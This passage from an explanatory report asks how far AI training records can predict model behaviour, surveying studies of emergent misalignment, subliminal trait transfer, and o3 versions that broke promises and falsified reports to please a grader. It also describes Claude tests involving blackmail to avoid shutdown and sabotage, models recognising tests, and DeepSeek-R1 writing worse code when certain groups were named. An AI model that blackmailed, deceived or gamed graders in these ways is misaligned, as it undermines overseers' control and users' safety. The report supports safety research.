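More information can also reduce trust, which may protect readers if they also check what they read. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (2026), 40 people read news stories with no notice about the use of AI, a one-line notice or a detailed one. Only the detailed notice lowered trust, but both notices led people to check the sources more often. The study was small, and it looked at how journalists use AI, not how developers train it.

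### When few people understand a certificate

The Swiss respondents trusted a label that many of them thought incomplete. Zhang and colleagues examine a different problem, in which buyers ignore a truthful certificate because they can't interpret it. Their formula multiplies the value of the extra reliability by the share of users who understand the certificate, then subtracts the value lost to slower answers. With the earlier values of 10 for reliability and 3 for slower answers, the better model looks worse by 1 if 20% of users understand the certificate, but better by 2 if 50% do (0.5 × 10 − 3).

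The model can also predict whether anyone will develop the reliable product. Suppose two providers offer equally fast, unreliable AI models that cost nothing to run. Each charges 5 and has half the users, who stay because they find it more convenient, so each earns 2.50 per user in the market. One provider considers switching to the reliable model, which costs 1 per user to run. Zhang and colleagues' formulas give the outcome after both providers adjust their prices, excluding the costs of development and the certificate.

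| Users who understand the certificate | Perceived advantage | Reliable model's market share | Its provider's earnings per user in the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1 | 43% | 1.88 |
| 50% | +2 | 53% | 2.84 |
| 100% | +7 | 70% | 4.90 |

At 20%, the provider would earn less than the 2.50 it earns now, even if development were free. At 50%, it would gain 0.34, so it would switch only if development and certification cost less than that. Users and providers together would gain far more from the switch. Each person who used the reliable model would create a net gain of 6 (10 for reliability, minus 3 for the delay and 1 for running costs), or about 3.20 per user in the market. If development cost 1, neither provider would pay for it, although the benefit would be more than three times the cost. Zhang and colleagues call this a "quality trap", which arises because users who can't read the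 certificate won't pay for reliability, though they would benefit from it as much as anyone else.

Zhang and colleagues did not measure how many people understand real certificates. The Swiss interviews suggest that the number depends heavily on what is being certified. Of 12 people, 11 had roughly the same idea of "security" as the label's designers, but only two had the same idea of "fair user interaction". The theory assumes that people who don't understand a certificate ignore it, but many of the Swiss respondents seem to have found the seal reassuring anyway. If buyers generally react like that, reliable models will sell better than the theory predicts, but so will any other model with an attractive seal.

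### Leaving it to experts

Buyers may not need to understand a training record if someone they trust can read it for them. A hospital's technical staff could study it before choosing a model, and journalists or regulators could publish what they find. Zhang and colleagues argue that credible, readable comparisons by third parties would increase the share of users across the market who recognize reliability. In the example, raising that share from 20% to 50% would change the reliable model's result from a loss to a modest gain, before development costs.

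This arrangement has worked elsewhere. Erlei and colleagues cite research finding that restaurant hygiene grades improved kitchens' practices and drew customers to better-graded restaurants. Diners don't need to know how to inspect a kitchen, because an inspector has already graded it. Public report cards on health care also influenced patients' choices, but they gave providers a reason to avoid patients who might worsen their results.

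Nobody has yet done the same for training records. The AI Accountability Lab's grades for the EU's public summaries don't cover what the training data implies about a model's reliability.

Evidence on how well experts use information about AI is mixed. Erlei and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists made better decisions with an AI assistant when its assessment was certain, but did not adjust their views properly when it was uncertain. In another, endoscopists were good at combining an AI's advice with their own judgment. Both studies concerned advice about individual patients, which is easier to act on than a description of training data. In Erlei and colleagues' own experiment, people who rated their AI literacy higher earned more, and those more familiar with the tasks delegated less.

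Expert buyers may also have different interests from the people who rely on the model. Zhang and colleagues note that the organization buying an AI system, the employee using it and the person harmed by its mistakes are often different. A hospital's purchasing department might understand a certificate and still choose the cheaper model, because patients would suffer much of the harm from its errors. Liability for those errors would change the hospital's incentives even if no patient read a certificate. When Scharowski and colleagues asked who should award an AI label, 49% of respondents named the government, 37% a nongovernmental organization and only 5% a company.

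AI agents might eventually act as expert buyers for people who can't afford human ones. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) simulated markets in which copies of GPT-5.1 both bought and sold expert services. The two remedies cost sellers 2 and 6, as in the laboratory markets with students. A seller who charges 4 and 6 for them earns 2 on the cheap remedy and nothing on the expensive one, so a careful buyer should expect to get the cheap one whatever she needs. The AI buyers focused on how low the prices were and overlooked these incentives. Over 16 rounds, most kept buying although many sellers continued to cheat them. Newer models may be shrewder, and judging a seller's motives is a different skill from reading technical documents.

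For now, experts can probably use provenance best to decide what to test. Because the developers of ChatGPT, Mistral and DeepSeek were in different countries, an analyst writing for the USC Center on Public Diplomacy compared how the models described world events. Mistral's answers about the war in Ukraine mentioned NATO and Europe far more than ChatGPT's did. The analyst could establish this difference only by comparing the answers.

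A better test of the experts' value would use models whose reliability researchers had already measured. Some hospital purchasing teams would see only the models' published test scores, while others would also see the models' training records. If the second group chose more reliable models, patients could benefit from the records without reading them.

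## What training records do not show about behavior

Buyers read a training record to predict how the model will behave. Researchers can test how well such predictions work by tuning a model on data they know completely and then looking for behavior they would not have expected from the data.

### Insecure code, and the same code for teaching

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues tuned language models on programming tasks in which every answer contained insecure code that the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The tuned models then praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice in conversations that had nothing to do with programming, according to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), a follow-up study by Dubiński, Betley and colleagues. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior leads to many other kinds.

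Betley and colleagues also tuned models on two control datasets. One contained secure code, and the other contained the same insecure answers, but with users asking for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security class. Neither dataset seemed to cause broad misbehavior.

A summary like those California and the EU require could describe the harmful dataset and the teaching dataset in the same words. Even someone who read every answer in both would find no difference, because only the users' requests differed. The effect also depended on the base model. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that it was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in one of Alibaba's Qwen models for programming.

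Dubiński and colleagues later found that the teaching dataset was less harmless than it had looked. They tuned GPT-4.1 on it and asked the model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck. Almost none of the answers were misaligned (harmful or hostile in ways the developer would not want). When the same questions were part of a request about preparing class materials, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. Models tuned on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with either wording. GPT-4o, tuned on the same teaching dataset, gave misaligned answers only 0.3% of the time with the classroom wording. A reader who knew the 2025 results would have judged the teaching data safe, which was roughly true for GPT-4o but not for GPT-4.1.

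Developers rarely tune a model on bad data alone, so Dubiński and colleagues also mixed the original insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the eight questions as usual, then again with an instruction to format each answer as text in the programming language Python.

| Model | Insecure code in the tuning data | Misaligned answers, usual wording | Misaligned answers, Python instruction |
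|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Knowing the share of insecure code in GPT-4o's tuning data would have helped a buyer little, since 20% caused nearly as much misbehavior as 90%. On some questions, misbehavior peaked at a moderate share and then declined. The order of training may matter more. When the researchers tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 ordinary conversations, only 0.41% of its answers were misaligned when the prompt included the Python instruction, though that was still about ten times the rate without it. If a record listed both datasets but not their order, a buyer could not use it to distinguish this model from one tuned on a mixture.

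These experiments were small and artificial, and they used models that OpenAI has since replaced. No developer would knowingly make insecure code a fifth of its tuning data, but a developer that collects code from the internet will collect some insecure code without knowing it and list it in its records only as "code".

### Traits passed on through numbers

A programmer who closely read the data in the insecure-code experiments would have noticed something wrong. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues described a stranger effect, which they called subliminal learning. They instructed one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers, such as "845, 778, 982". They then tuned a second model, the student, on the numbers the teacher produced. When asked for its favorite animal, the student sometimes gave answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", although nothing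 in the data mentioned cats.

According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small Qwen model. Other researchers found it in one of Google's Gemma models. The paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a tuning method that saves computing resources by training a small set of added weights and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, the effect may be less of a concern for developers that retrain all of a model's weights, and a useful record would have to state the tuning method.

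Subliminal learning works mainly when teacher and student share a base model. *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* (Engels and Nanda, 2026) describes it as a transfer between models with the same initialization, meaning the same starting weights. Lineage is therefore more informative here than the training data. A reviewer could read every number in the data and learn nothing about cats. If she knew that the two models shared a base model, she would know that traits might have passed between them, and she could test the teacher to find out which. If the developer didn't disclose the relationship, a fingerprint might help her establish it.

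California's law therefore misses the more useful fact, since developers don't have to name the model that wrote their synthetic data.

Engels and Nanda, of Google DeepMind, found that a teacher model can also matter in a commercial developer's own training. They studied a version of Google's Gemini that had been pretrained and then tuned on example answers, without reinforcement learning. Unlike other models, it expressed negative emotions, got confused about the date, and resorted to blackmail in a highly contrived test. They compared Gemini's tuning with that of Olmo, an open model, and traced the date confusion and the blackmail largely to the teacher model that had written the example answers.

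Removing the examples that cause the problem often doesn't fix it. Engels and Nanda found small sets of prompts for which switching to another teacher's answers removed the two traits, while dropping the prompts did not. Perhaps the remaining examples still carried the traits and the new teacher's answers counteracted them. Subliminal learning is only one of seven explanations they considered, and they still don't know which examples, or which features of the examples, are responsible. If researchers inside the company can't find the cause in the data, a customer who has only a summary of it is unlikely to find it.

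### Versions from one training run

Developers save many versions of a model during training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single run of reinforcement learning. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training, so these versions differ from the o3 that customers used.

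A model tuned with an automatic grader may learn to do what its developer intends, or it may learn to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards only what the developer intends, both kinds of model behave identically.

To separate them, Højmark and colleagues tuned copies of each version on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership insisted on honesty. Another set reversed these preferences. They then gave each copy a programming task that it needed a certain editing tool to finish, but it had to promise a supervisor not to use that tool.

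| Version of o3 | Broke its promise after reading that the grader rewards finishing | Broke its promise after reading that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version already broke the promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents, so most of the change came from the documents in which the grader rewarded honesty. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, produced a similar pattern.

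Højmark and colleagues also tested harmless choices of programming style, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 tests, later versions of the model followed the grader's supposed preference more than earlier ones did. The trend was strong on two of the four main programming tests and weak or uncertain on the other two. When the documents instead described conflicts between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and EU law, the results changed much less during training.

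All four versions have the same developer and lineage, and lists of their training data would be much the same. A record could also state how long each version was trained, but a buyer would then need to know how longer training affects behavior. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) tries to explain this with a mathematical framework for the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. If the framework becomes good enough to predict behavior, a record describing those pressures would be more useful than one listing data sources.

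Customers could not repeat this experiment, because it requires tuning model versions that OpenAI does not release. They can at least ask which version a test result refers to.

### Which alignment training carries over

Developers also tune models specifically to behave well, and experiments at Anthropic suggest that this part of a training record is harder to interpret than a buyer might expect. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tuned Claude Sonnet 4 further in different ways, then placed it in fictional dilemmas where it could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, sabotage a rival AI's research or frame someone for a crime.

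| Extra tuning data | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI resisting similar temptations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| An AI resisting them and explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million tokens | 1% |
| An AI advising users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

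The examples that helped least would probably sound the most reassuring in a training record, where they would appear as "10,000 examples of an AI refusing to behave unethically." The advice to users matched the best result with less than 1/28 of the text, though it looks less relevant because the AI in it faces no temptation. The number of examples is as poor a guide to behavior as the number of physicians who rated a chatbot's answers.

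Most of the improvement came from a rewriting step. To produce the advice, Claude drafted an answer and then rewrote it to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that sets out how Claude should behave. Without the rewriting, the rate of misbehavior was 19%, barely better than with no extra tuning. A buyer would need to know about that step and that it mattered.

Some of the training had surprisingly broad effects. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about admirable AIs. None of this material was aimed at the test scenarios, yet the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In further experiments, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through later reinforcement learning. The researchers had expected such documents to help, so people who can experiment with training can predict some of its effects.

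Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios similar to the blackmail test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5. A record that disclosed such training would help a buyer directly, as would one that disclosed benchmark contamination.

Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a limited set of situations and that they can't rule out harmful behavior elsewhere. Lindsey (2026) was more pessimistic in December in *Interpretability team priorities update*. He starts with the need to understand misbehavior in current models, and writes that alignment training often carries over poorly to new situations, so efforts to shape Claude's character may change its behavior only in narrow contexts.

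Earlier training can also change the effect of later training. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment tuning can end up with different values, depending on the documents they were trained on beforehand. A company that tunes a downloaded model and describes only its own data, as both California and the EU appear to allow, may therefore leave out the earlier training that determines its tuning's effect.

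### A flaw that origin helped to find

The best case for provenance is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), in which the American security company CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with downloadable weights. CrowdStrike wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer that had no bearing on the task, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It sent every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 requests, and ran the same requests on other models for comparison.

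DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of its answers when the prompt didn't describe the customer, and in 27.2% when the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. Its code was also significantly less secure when the prompt mentioned Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China. The model refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning the whole answer in its written reasoning, while Western models almost never refused.

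The exact size of the Tibet effect is uncertain. Each description produced only 250 answers, and with 121 descriptions, some will look bad by chance. A language model also graded the answers, although it agreed with a human about whether code was vulnerable in 91% of the 85 answers both checked. There is less doubt about the refusals. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without any filters that DeepSeek might add to its app, so the refusals must come from the model's training.

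Knowing where the model came from helped CrowdStrike decide what to look for. The company describes political biases in a Chinese model as fairly "easy to anticipate", since Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A tester who knew nothing about the developer would have had little reason to check whether the model writes a worse payment program when the customer is in Tibet.

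DeepSeek's provenance only gave researchers a reason to test its model. Most people would expect a Chinese model to be censored, but nobody could have predicted from its origin that insecure code would rise by eight percentage points. CrowdStrike doesn't know the cause. It thinks DeepSeek probably didn't train the model to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests that political training may have taught the model negative associations with certain groups, which then affected the code it wrote, and this would be a form of emergent misalignment.

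The result also depends on how a model was tuned, which a simple origin label would miss. CrowdStrike tested a smaller model that DeepSeek had made by tuning Meta's Llama on DeepSeek-R1's answers, and its biases were often more extreme than R1's. If a company built a product on that model and named only the base weights, its customers would read "Llama" and think of an American model.

People who let a model's origin guide their search for flaws may find them only where they already suspect them. CrowdStrike also ran its political descriptions on Western models, but it had chosen those descriptions with the Chinese government's sensitivities in mind. It notes that other models may have their own trigger words, but nobody has an equally obvious list to try on an American model.

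### What a fuller record would fix

Some of these problems arise because training records are not detailed enough. A developer could name the teacher model, give the order of training, identify the version and describe how it produced its example answers. An expert could make some use of each of these facts, and the developer could disclose them without publishing its data.

Other problems would remain even if the developer published every file, because nobody can yet reliably predict how training on a given file will change a model's behavior. Betley and colleagues knew what was in their insecure-code dataset. They could explain afterwards why the version in which users requested the code for a class seemed harmless, since a helpful assistant might write insecure code for that purpose. But this explanation did not let them predict what GPT-4.1 would do when a question mentioned a class.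 Solving this problem requires more experiments rather than more disclosure.

Behavior also depends on how a company deploys the model, which the developer's record can't cover. Most companies that use a model give it a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that precedes every conversation. CrowdStrike put its descriptions of the customer in the system prompt. Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4 sabotaged research considerably more often in a test scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude. Companies routinely give their assistants names of their own. One fictional scenario doesn't show that renaming a customer-service assistant makes it dangerous, but companies probably wouldn't think to check whether a new name changes its behavior.

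Even a well-meant system prompt can trigger bad behavior that a model doesn't otherwise show. Some developers use inoculation prompting, in which they add an instruction during training that makes bad behavior in the data seem expected, so that the model doesn't learn it as a habit. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model behaved well without a system prompt, but it gave misaligned answers again when they told it that it was a "maximally truth-seeking AI". In another experiment, they used an inoculation prompt about adopting unexpected characters to stop a model from taking on the persona of Hitler. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters brought the persona back.

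A company that buys such a model could have the complete training record and still include a sentence in its own system prompt that causes problems. CrowdStrike therefore advises companies to test a programming assistant in the environment where they will use it rather than rely on general benchmarks.

### What behavioral tests add and what they miss

A behavioral test measures the result of training without requiring anyone to understand the cause. It would detect a model's tendency to blackmail whether that tendency came from the pretraining text, a teacher or the grader. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes three approaches: fixed tests for known risks, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behavior. OpenAI says each has its limits.

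Models sometimes recognize tests, as Volkswagen's cars did, and OpenAI reports that this has already affected the results of alignment tests. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* reports that training o3 not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule, reduced the rate of these actions across 26 tests from 13.0% to 0.4%. The share of cases in which o3 wrote that it might be in a test also rose, from 2.3% to 4.5%. The researchers think that awareness of being tested probably explains part of the improvement. The increase looks too small to explain most of it, unless o3 often recognized a test without saying so.

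Lindsey warns that a model's answers and written reasoning may reveal less over time, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this kind of unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models. Højmark and colleagues cite a measurement of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, which found signs that the model was taking account of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes where it had written nothing about one. Only someone with access to the model's internals can make such a measurement, so customers have to rely on what the developer reports.

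Building tests from real use can make them less recognizable. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes how OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details, and has a new model write the next reply in place of the old one. Such tests also cover topics that nobody thought to include in a benchmark. A hospital could do something similar with its own past questions and system prompt.

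However, replayed conversations are a poor way to find rare problems. OpenAI says they represent only risks that occur above a certain frequency, while a traditional test can target a behavior that rarely occurs.

A training record can save a great deal of work here. For example, in another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to their standard questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

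Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is about fishing and that the model gives a misaligned answer in 8.7% of those. A tester replaying ordinary conversations would need about 34,000 of them for a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer, but a tester who knew that the model had trained on fish recipes could ask about fishing directly and would need only 33 answers. The training record would have to mention fish, because a summary that said only "recipes" might lead the tester to ask about other foods, such as cakes. It would not have to mention the poison, which an honest developer would have removed if it had known about it.
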